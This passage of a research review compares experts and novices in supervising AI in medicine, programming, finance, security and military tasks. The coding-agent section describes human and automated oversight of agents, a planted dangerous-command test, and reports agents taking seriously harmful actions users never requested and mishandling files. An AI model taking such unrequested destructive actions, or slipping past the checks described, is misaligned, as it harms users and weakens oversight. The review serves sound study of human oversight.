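| Experienced radiologists | 83% | 83% | 67% |

The radiologists did no better with correct advice than with none. In recordings of participants thinking aloud, radiologists were more likely than new doctors to dismiss the AI's advice without reconsidering the evidence. They were also barely better than the new doctors at catching errors.

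The study had only 12 radiologists, so 83% means ten people and 67% means eight. The differences in accuracy between radiologists and novices were not statistically significant. The timing of the advice may also have made the radiologists look more stubborn than they were. Eight of them saw the AI's advice only after the other information, while the novices in the table saw everything at once. Participants at every level ignored the AI more often when its advice came later.

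Unlike some students, none of the radiologists based their diagnosis on the AI's answer from the start, but wrong advice still influenced them. When the AI contradicted them, they often looked for a diagnosis that would fit both views. One novice who made the same mistake of compromising saw clear signs of COPD, read that the AI had ruled it out, and settled on emphysema, a related form of lung damage. Jussupow and colleagues found that people did best when they questioned both their own reasoning and the AI's.

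Larger studies confirm that clinicians often reject good advice, but they don't show that experts do so more than novices. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined the results of six experiments in which more than 300 medical professionals gave a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's. When the AI disagreed with their first diagnosis, clinicians kept their own answer 72% of the time. Rejecting correct advice was more common than following wrong advice.

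Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, a study of 125 radiologists, other doctors and trainees who looked for bleeding on head scans. Underreliance hurt their performance more than overreliance did. It was also associated with high uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people reject advice mainly because they are sure of themselves.

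### Trained tutors and a trade-off

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found that novices were too trusting of AI and experts too sceptical, as people usually expect. They recruited 47 trained tutors and 48 other people online, and asked them to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise credits the student's effort on something specific, which "good job" does not. The researchers selected examples so that GPT-4's verdicts were right on 80% of them. The table shows how often each group was wrong, first with no AI and then with GPT-4's verdict but no explanation.

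| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors with AI | Others, no AI | Others with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples the AI got wrong | 51.6% | 66.0% | 53.6% | 75.5% |
| Examples the AI got right | 25.1% | 20.6% | 22.3% | 13.4% |

Tutors caught a larger share of the AI's errors than the others did (34.0% against 24.5%), but they also overrode a larger share of its correct answers (20.6% against 13.4%). Because the AI was usually right, the others were slightly more accurate overall (74.2% against 70.3%). If these rates stayed the same, tutors would be more accurate only if the AI were wrong on more than about 43% of examples.

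Without AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the other participants, so this study provides little evidence about domain expertise. The tutors had training and a professional identity, but their average age was 22. The AI influenced them less, whether it was right or wrong, which reduced one kind of error and increased the other. The mammogram, eardrum and resident studies did not find this trade-off.

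### People who consider themselves experts

Confidence may produce this resistance even without professional training. Wolczynski and colleagues asked 455 online participants to make eight financial decisions with AI advice, and classed the 115 who rated their own financial skills most highly as experts. The AI advised some participants on every decision and withheld advice from the rest on two of the first six. The researchers then compared how often people accepted its advice on the last two decisions.

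| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Other participants | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Self-rated experts accepted far less advice than other participants, but the gap was smaller when the AI had sometimes abstained. Abstention seems to have kept them from losing interest in the advice. On decisions where their first answer was poor, self-rated experts who always received advice accepted 56.7% of it early on and 41.4% later. Among those whose AI sometimes abstained, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%.

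The researchers suggest that weighing advice is tiring for people who already have a firm opinion. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimate that this reduced effort accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the increase in acceptance.

Skill did not have the same effect as confidence. When Wolczynski and colleagues used people's accuracy on earlier decisions instead of their self-ratings, they found no sign that abstention affected accurate and inaccurate people differently. The experiment therefore cannot show how qualified professionals would respond, although national-security experts have also discounted algorithmic advice.

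Low acceptance of the AI's advice was sometimes harmless, because every decision had two good options. On the last two decisions, when a participant had already chosen one of them, the AI recommended the other. The AI also never recommended a poor option, so the experiment could not test whether abstention makes confident people more willing to accept wrong advice as well as good advice. If it does, it will lower their catch rate.

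## Do skilled programmers supervise coding agents better?

A programmer supervises a coding agent through a whole task as it changes files and runs commands, whereas a doctor using diagnostic software judges one suggestion at a time. The agent can do damage before the programmer has seen any result, so supervising it takes more than judging answers.

### How a programmer works with an agent

The programmer types an instruction, such as a request to let customers download their invoices. The agent, a language model connected to software tools, reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes or stops to ask a question. The programmer looks at the result and sends another instruction. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a typical session with the company's agent, Claude Code, has about four of these rounds, and each instruction leads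 to about ten actions. People make about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

While it works, a coding agent may ask for permission to run a command or change a file, and the programmer approves or refuses. The programmer therefore has to check the agent's actions as well as the finished code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the code.

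*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) lists four forms of oversight that earlier researchers identified by interviewing developers. A developer can set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent, watch the agent as it runs, or review the result afterwards. Agents seldom prompt this oversight themselves. In the real sessions that *SWE-chat* (2026) analysed, agents like Claude Code asked a clarifying question in only 3% of turns, and users typically caught errors only when they inspected the output.

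### Expertise and success

Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Its model, Claude, read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precise the user's directions were, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user more often corrected Claude or was corrected by it.

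This measures expertise in the task at hand, not seniority or general programming ability. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she specifies exactly which accounting rules a Python script must enforce and notices the month-end case it gets wrong.

Claude also judged whether users achieved what they set out to do. Anthropic called a session a verified success only if the transcript also contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's explicit confirmation. It called a session troubled if the transcript showed clear evidence of failure, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. The rates below come from comparing sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and users from the same broad occupational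 group.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate to expert) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate to expert) |
| Verified success, troubled sessions | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success, troubled sessions | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate to expert) |
| Troubled session abandoned with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

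Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so most of the benefit came from a working knowledge of the problem. Being a professional programmer mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

The figures for troubled sessions come closest to measuring supervision, because in those sessions something had visibly gone wrong and the user had to correct the agent. Experts succeeded almost four times as often as novices.

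But a successful session can still produce unsafe code. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent for a web page where customers can see their orders. The agent builds it, the tests pass and the owner is pleased, but anyone who changes a number in the page's address can read a stranger's order. By Anthropic's definition, this session is a verified success, though it would have been a failure if a security engineer had noticed the flaw and given up on the session.

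The ratings of expertise and success were also not independent, because the same model inferred both from the same transcript. Telling the agent to run tests makes a user look more expert, and if the tests pass, that counts as evidence of success. A session that goes badly may also make the user look less expert than they are. Anthropic reports that its ratings agreed with those of a strong reference model in most sessions, but the two models could share a bias.

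Expert users also had more to supervise. Each of their instructions set off about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for novices. If experts checked the same amount of material per instruction as novices, they would leave much more of the agent's work unread.

### Does practice with the tool improve supervision?

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), looked at users' experience with the tool. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them with full auto-approval, which lets the agent work without stopping to ask permission. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, stopping it in the middle of its work in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

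Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy as users gain experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. Other research also portrays experienced developers as active supervisors. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers, contrasts their work with "vibe coding", in which people trust the AI instead of reviewing its code carefully. According to research reviewed in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), experienced developers rarely vibe code. They steer the agent and edit its output step by step because they consider its first attempts unreliable, whereas novices struggle to use agents effectively.

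The same figures could reflect growing trust. A user who has switched off permission prompts can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so more auto-approval would probably lead to more interruptions even if people were paying less attention. Anthropic mentions two other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and everyone started with manual approval because it was the default. The most experienced users had also reached 750 sessions within about five months of signing up, and people who use the agent that heavily may have trusted it more from the beginning.

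People's reasons for interrupting agents don't establish whether skilled programmers supervise them better. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, which may mean they had caught an error. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had received enough help to continue alone, or wanted to do the next step themselves.

Anthropic also counted interruptions but not the mistakes that warranted them, so its data can't show whether experienced users stopped a larger share of the agent's mistakes. They would interrupt more often if they did, but also if they gave the agent harder work and it made more mistakes.

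Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still pay little attention to the actions they approve. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did this more often, as did those who knew of security or privacy incidents. The link with incidents may arise because heavy users hear about more of them and also tire of seeing more prompts, but the survey cannot confirm this. Wu and colleagues also describe a survey of 448 Microsoft developers in which those with more AI experience were willing to accept more autonomy.

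People therefore seem to pay less attention to an agent's individual actions as they gain practice with it. Whether that is dangerous depends on how much protection those checks gave. Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in making this argument, but when it later tested how well people check permission prompts, they did very badly.

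### Dangerous commands among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users are more critical of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, rejecting 39% of them, though they may reject a plan merely because they would prefer another.

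Anthropic measured vigilance directly with a planted-error test, in which researchers put known mistakes among ordinary AI outputs to see whether people notice them. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

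The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The check is a model that examines each action and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's totals imply the following breakdown.

| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
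| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added almost no protection beyond the automated check. Of the 116 commands that the check allowed, they stopped six, or about 5%. They stopped about 15% of the commands that it blocked, so the commands that the check missed also seem to have been harder for people to catch.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so these percentages compare different people rather than the same person over time. Still, the drop is what one would expect if people stop reading prompts that are nearly always harmless. If so, experience with the tool could make an operator worse at catching dangerous commands, since experienced users have answered the most prompts.

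Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. It didn't break them down by skill, so they can't show whether expert programmers did better. A few testers could have been excellent reviewers, since the average would still be 13.6% if one in ten caught every dangerous command and the rest caught about 4%.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual, but people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The published results also cover only dangerous commands, so they don't show how often the software blocks safe ones.

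Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model classified 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings and may have used them for different kinds of work.

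Even an attentive expert may approve a harmful command if the permission prompt gives too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, because prompts show a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. A skilled programmer might know to read the script first, but would have to interrupt other work to do so, perhaps many times a day.

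Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Someone examining a single important change is better placed to catch problems than someone answering their fiftieth prompt, and may catch far more than the testers did.

### Flaws in code that works

A programmer who misses a bad action may still catch bad code when reviewing the result, but this seems to depend heavily on whether the code visibly fails. In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed the automatic checks, and sometimes contained a defect the checks missed.

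Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and many who missed them were highly confident. Some ran only generic checks or never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and others had the evidence but misinterpreted it. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues conducted beforehand, one person said they rarely looked at what the agent was doing unless something wasn't working. Anthropic's data on troubled sessions concern visible problems, so experts' better record of recovery may not extend to errors that nobody notices.

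Security flaws are often easy to miss because insecure code can work perfectly for an honest user. Early experiments on whether AI assistants make such flaws more common produced conflicting results. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises three of them. Perry and colleagues gave security-related tasks to 47 students and professionals, and found that those using an early model called Codex wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to overestimate its security. Sandoval and colleagues tested 58 students with Codex and found at most a 10% increase in critical security bugs. Asare and colleagues found that GitHub Copilot, another assistant, improved security on a more complex problem but not on a simpler one.

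In Perry's experiment, participants who trusted the AI less and put more effort into their prompts wrote more secure code, according to *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026). But they may already have known more about security, so distrust was not necessarily what helped them.

Mousavi and colleagues ran a newer experiment with 44 professional developers who had at least a year of Java experience. Each completed one task with Copilot and another without it. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. The other, which was harder, was to let an application read a user's Gmail inbox with the user's consent. The researchers told participants that they would assess the code's security as well as whether it worked.

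Copilot helped developers write working code. On the Gmail task, 20 of the 22 developers who used it succeeded, compared with 10 of the 22 who didn't. Developers with more programming experience, or with experience of the Google software involved, were also more likely to succeed. But none of the solutions was fully secure, with or without Copilot and whatever the developer's background. Every version of the encrypted connection, for instance, failed to check that the server's security certificate matched its address.

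Few developers realised that their code was insecure. Three said the solution they had written with Copilot was insecure, and eight said this about the one they had written alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Less experienced programmers seemed to judge the security of their code less accurately, but this could also be due to chance.

Only two of the 44 participants deliberately raised security with Copilot, and both had rated their knowledge of security highly. One told Copilot to act as a security expert. The code it first wrote still accepted any certificate, which would let an attacker impersonate the server, but Copilot corrected this when the developer told it to double-check. The other asked for a security review, received some sensible recommendations and ended the task without following them.

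Mousavi and colleagues later added a request for a security review to the end of participants' saved conversations. Copilot then corrected 13 of 14 cases in which the code might use an outdated encryption standard, but only 42% of the missing address checks, and it missed several flaws in the Gmail task. A developer could therefore have removed some flaws just by asking for a review, but removing others required someone who could recognise them. Copilot ran on GPT-4o at the time, and current models may find more.

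*From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between knowledge and behaviour. The researchers interviewed 15 professional developers about security, then watched 14 of them work with a coding agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More experienced developers described security risks more precisely in the interviews. But none of the 14 mentioned security in their first instruction to the agent, even though some had just explained the relevant risks.

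Only two of the 14 developers caught flaws that the task description had not mentioned. One noticed that the agent's code accepted whatever user ID a request contained, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the agent whether there were any more security concerns, and it raised a type of attack that the developer had not considered. One of the two had entered the profession before AI assistants became widespread, and the other had entered as they were spreading.

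Bappy and colleagues conclude that experience did not reliably predict who worked securely. Their study was a poor test of this, because all the participants had between one and five years' experience and only two succeeded, which is too few to show a pattern. The study does suggest that developers need the habit of asking about security as well as knowledge of it. The setting may have discouraged that habit, since one developer who was satisfied with the agent's output said it would not have satisfied him at work.

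In a company, a colleague often reviews code before it goes into use. That reviewer may catch what the operator missed, but doing so takes extra work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used data from 718 firms and found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. The agents may have produced worse code, or the operators may have checked it less thoroughly before passing it on. In either case, some of the supervision shifted from operators to reviewers.

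### What beginners correct

*Beyond Correctness* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026) studied 145 first-year software engineering students at the University of Sydney, who kept journals of their work with AI over a semester. The students rated the AI's output as perfect in 82% of the 962 exchanges they recorded, and reported major errors in only five exchanges.

In the other exchanges, students described 172 interventions. About 74% concerned output that did not suit the task, for example because it was too generic or went beyond the project's scope. Only about 17% concerned incorrect output. Where the researchers could tell what a student had done, students changed the output directly in about half of the interventions, changed the prompt in 28%, and rejected the output outright in only 7%.

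These beginners actively corrected their agents, in ways that resemble professionals' corrections. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey reported stepping in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked. Anyone who knows what they want can notice when an agent produces something else, but recognizing that plausible work is wrong takes knowledge of the subject. The students may have reported so few errors because they lacked that knowledge.

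The AI may also have made few errors. Nobody checked the output independently, so the number of errors students missed is unknown. Students also had to describe an intervention in the journal only if they had reported a flaw, which gave them a reason to choose "perfect". The course focused on design and used tools that require little programming, so suitability naturally came up more often than it would in a programming course. Shakiba and Chaffey had no experienced group for comparison either.

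Students' confidence in their evaluation was 0.43 points lower, on a five-point scale, when they saw minor flaws in an output than when the same students considered an output perfect. A supervisor who used confidence to decide which work to recheck would probably have checked the students' corrections and not any errors they had missed.

### Felt speed and measured speed

Experienced programmers can also misjudge how their work with AI is going. In early 2025, the research organisation METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects. It randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for and timed each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Yet the developers estimated afterwards that AI had reduced their working time by 20%, according to the programmer Simon Willison's account of the trial.

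These developers knew their projects well and did not accept the AI's work blindly. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that they accepted less than 44% of the code it generated and spent 9% of their time cleaning up AI code. Careful supervision may have contributed to their slowdown, which they misjudged despite their domain expertise. Willison suspected they lacked experience with the tools, because learning to work much faster with AI takes longer than people expect.

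METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, including ten from the original trial. The returning developers finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI (the confidence interval runs from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the new ones 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). METR considers these data unreliable because between 30% and 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. Those people and tasks might have shown the largest gains, so METR believes the true speed-up was probably greater. The 19% slowdown in the original trial should not be taken to describe current agents.

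The gap between perceived and measured speed is harder to dismiss. In a survey from February to April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had helped them. The median respondent said it made them three times as fast, while median estimates of the increase in their work's value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group, possibly because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their own speed.

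A programmer who misjudges her own speed could still be good at noticing an agent's mistakes. But developers in Mousavi's study overrated the security of their code, and participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were often confident about code with defects they had missed. So when an experienced programmer says she checks her agent carefully, that is weak evidence that she would catch its next mistake.

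## How do novice and expert analysts differ when they use AI?

Analysts turn evidence into judgements, such as whether a company is a good investment or whether a child is in danger. A programmer can run an agent's code to see whether it works, but an analyst may not learn for years whether a judgement was right. This makes an AI's mistakes harder to notice. It also makes them harder to study, because a researcher who doesn't know the right answer can't calculate what share of the AI's mistakes analysts catch.

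The evidence on analysts is thinner than in medicine. Few studies have a known right answer, and many use students or online workers instead of professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that the choice of participants affects whether a study finds automation bias. It covers nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and gave them tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all tested domain experts on tasks that fitted their work.

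Online workers who earn more by working faster have little reason to check an AI's advice, so studies of them may exaggerate how readily a professional would follow it. But AI errors also misled experienced radiologists and breast screening readers working in their own field.

### Consultants

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave 573 consultants at Boston Consulting Group data science tasks outside their skills. Most of the consultants reported no coding experience. One group could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and had 20 minutes of training in it. The others learned to use public resources such as Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Each consultant had 90 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn from coding, statistics and prediction. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could not complete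 them alone.

Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than consultants without it on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on prediction. As a group, they still did worse than professional data scientists who worked without AI. Those who already had some coding skill matched the data scientists on coding and statistics, but not on prediction. Anthropic's study of coding sessions showed a similar pattern, where most of the improvement came between novices and people with a working knowledge of the problem.

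The consultants who used ChatGPT do not seem to have learned any data science from it. When they later answered technical questions without it, they did no better than the consultants who hadn't used it. They were also worse at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve. Using the tool had not taught them where it fails, which is the part of tool experience that matters most for safety.

Wiles and colleagues measured the quality of the finished work, not how many of ChatGPT's mistakes the consultants caught. A consultant with no training in statistics could notice that a program had crashed, but would struggle to notice that ChatGPT had chosen the wrong statistical test. That may be one reason the gain was largest in coding. The data scientists did not use AI, so the experiment can't show how well experts would have supervised it. Only 487 of the 986 enrolled consultants submitted work,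 so the results may leave out many of those who struggled most.

Consultants can also miss an AI's error even when they have the knowledge to recognise it, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues showed in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an earlier experiment at the same firm. In one task, consultants used a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a fictional company on which of its brands to invest in. The spreadsheet seemed sufficient, but details in the interviews pointed to a different answer, which GPT-4 tended to miss. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI answered correctly, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used it.

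Most consultants could do this task without AI, and the notes they were given contained the evidence against GPT-4's answer. Some of those using GPT-4 probably accepted its answer without reading the notes closely enough. On a different set of tasks, which GPT-4 handled well, it improved everyone's work and helped the weaker consultants most. Those results alone don't show that weaker consultants are the ideal users of AI, because they don't measure how those consultants cope when it is wrong.

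### Security analysts

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) compared novices and experts directly on problems with known answers. Its 48 participants practised reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code. Security analysts use it to study malicious software and find weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Half the participants considered themselves experts and half novices, and the experts did understand more when they worked without AI.

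Each participant analysed two programs and had help from a language model on one of them, chosen at random. The model could summarise a section of code, suggest clearer names for its parts or look for vulnerabilities. Participants then explained how to obtain a secret file from the program, and the researchers graded each explanation from 0 to 8. They calculated a rate of understanding by dividing this score by the time taken.

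With AI, the novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute while the experts gained little, and Basque and colleagues could no longer detect a difference between the two groups. But with 24 people in each group, they could easily have missed a real difference. Another part of the paper gives the novices' rate without AI as 0.06, which would make their improvement much smaller.

Some novices also remained far behind the experts even with AI, which the average doesn't show. The ten participants with the highest rates when using AI were five novices and five experts, but nine of the ten with the lowest rates were novices. An employer who relied on the average might wrongly assume that AI had made novices interchangeable with experts.

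Participants made at least one factual mistake in 20 of the 96 explanations, and half of these came from people using AI. So AI did not make mistakes more common overall, but it did introduce a new kind. Three participants reported a nonexistent buffer overflow, a flaw that lets a program write more data to a block of memory than the block can hold. In each case the model had suggested it, and nobody working without AI made a similar mistake. The three reported the flaw despite spending more than three times the average time on that code.

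A skilled analyst can recognise this kind of error by tracing what the code does. One expert rejected a different vulnerability that the model had invented, and one novice gave up on the vulnerability search because it seemed unreliable. But Basque and colleagues write that the model's inventions also harmed some experts. Three cases are too few to compare how often experts and novices catch these errors.

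Experts may have been better than novices at deciding where to spend their time. When they used AI, they went through several standard algorithms much faster and spent longer on some of the code that was unique to the program. The model named 85% of standard algorithms correctly, compared with 66% for people. On other code, it was right 57% of the time and people were right 65% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Shifting effort to the unusual code therefore makes sense, but the experts may also have spent longer there because the AI gave them poor suggestions to check.

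Previous use of language models for reverse engineering did not predict how well participants did. Those who had used them often asked fewer questions, about 20 per program compared with 35 for the others, but this had no detectable effect on their understanding. The participants used models such as GPT-4o, which are now old, and newer models may report fewer vulnerabilities that don't exist.

Other research on security teams rarely compares skill levels. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes Microsoft's 2023 trial of its Security Copilot, which made 149 novices 7% more accurate. The trial included no experts, and Microsoft had an interest in the result. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes a small study of master's students. Those with a language model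 did better on routine tasks such as spotting fraudulent emails, but sometimes followed its wrong suggestions on harder ones. The researchers compared students by psychological resilience, not by skill.

In a security operations centre, analysts sort through alerts to find the few that indicate a real attack. The practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) named overreliance as a central concern about using language models for this work, but their concern doesn't establish how often it happens. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a centre that introduced an AI assistant to gather evidence and draft reports, while analysts kept the final decision. Apart from two researchers who worked there, only analysts whom managers considered experienced could use it. This may have been a sensible precaution, but the deployment therefore can't show whether novices would have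 been less safe.

### Investors

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) studied AI advice on a question with no right answer. They recruited 240 American investors online and asked them to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The researchers had chosen the companies so that any order was defensible. Participants discussed their ranking with an AI and then ranked the companies again. The AI always argued for an order that the software had assigned by rotation before the conversation began.

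The researchers measured how far people moved by adding up the number of places each company's position differed from the AI's order. If the AI ranks three companies A, B, C and a participant ranks them B, A, C, the distance is 2, because two companies are each one place out. The greatest possible distance is 4. The table compares participants by their self-rated investment experience.

| | Beginner or intermediate (152 people) | Advanced or expert (88 people) |
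|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 52.0% | 38.6% |
| Average movement towards the AI's ranking | 1.40 | 0.96 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1 to 7) | 5.14 | 4.29 |
| Increase in confidence (on a 100-point scale) | 8.8 | 4.0 |

Less experienced investors moved further towards the AI, but this difference and the one in the first row were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The differences in felt influence and confidence remained significant. Rahman and colleagues describe the whole comparison as exploratory. Participants rated their own expertise, as in Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment on financial decisions, and only nine of the 88 in the more experienced group called themselves experts.

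None of the rankings in the experiment was wrong, so it could not test whether people catch errors. It measures how easily the AI could persuade them, which is only part of what makes an operator unsafe. The increase in people's confidence is more worrying than the shift in their rankings. Discussing the evidence may have given them some reason to feel surer, but the AI's preference for one order did not. If an AI made a real mistake, an inexperienced investor might follow it and feel less need to check it.

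The more experienced investors rated the AI higher for honesty and ethics, even though they seemed to follow it less. As with Skitka's students, their opinion of the system poorly predicted whether they would rely on it.

### Intelligence and military judgements

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people usually gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. National-security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. They also gave little weight to advice from people, so they may have been confident in their own judgement rather than suspicious of algorithms.

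An analyst cannot check a forecast against the facts when making it. Domain expertise can help her spot a bad argument, but if the advice is only a number, she has to decide how much to trust its source. Because the advice in this experiment was generally useful, discounting it made forecasts less accurate. The result is an example of under-reliance, and does not show whether the professionals would have resisted bad advice better than lay people.

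General knowledge of AI may have a less straightforward effect on how people respond to advice. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 members of the public in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

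People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after about 20% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know a little about AI overestimate their understanding of it, while those who know more are aware of its limits.

But these percentages include changes towards right answers as well as wrong ones, so they don't show who judged the advice best. The sample also included few real experts on AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

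Many participants could barely do the task. In five practice rounds without time pressure, they identified an average of 2.65 aircraft correctly, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who cannot tell a friendly aircraft from a hostile one loses little by following unreliable advice. The images in the harder rounds completely hid one identifying feature, so even a skilled participant could not always have recognised a wrong recommendation.

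Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey of similar age who had also attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's answer by eye. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the survey participants.

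People did not catch the AI's error in all of the remaining wrong-advice rounds. Someone who had already chosen the wrong answer had no reason to switch, and so was not counted as following the AI. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. Judging by the number of rounds, this figure probably includes many in which the AI had agreed with the person's first answer, so it is a poor measure of under-reliance.

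Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education, which includes training in AI, may explain why they followed wrong advice less often. However, after the researchers adjusted for group, a person's knowledge and experience of AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of their practice answers right compared with 52% for the public. The groups still differed in how often they followed wrong advice after adjusting for these scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

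The cadets may also have taken the task more seriously, since it resembled work they might do as officers. And they took part in 2025, three years after the public did, when many more people had used AI. Horowitz told Defense One, in *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

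Serving personnel may be more reluctant to follow AI than either group. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real system that helps choose targets. According to the abstract, in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they tended to be averse to the system's advice, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. They were less averse when the system explained its recommendations, but this is an improvement only if the recommendations were right.

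### Child-welfare screeners

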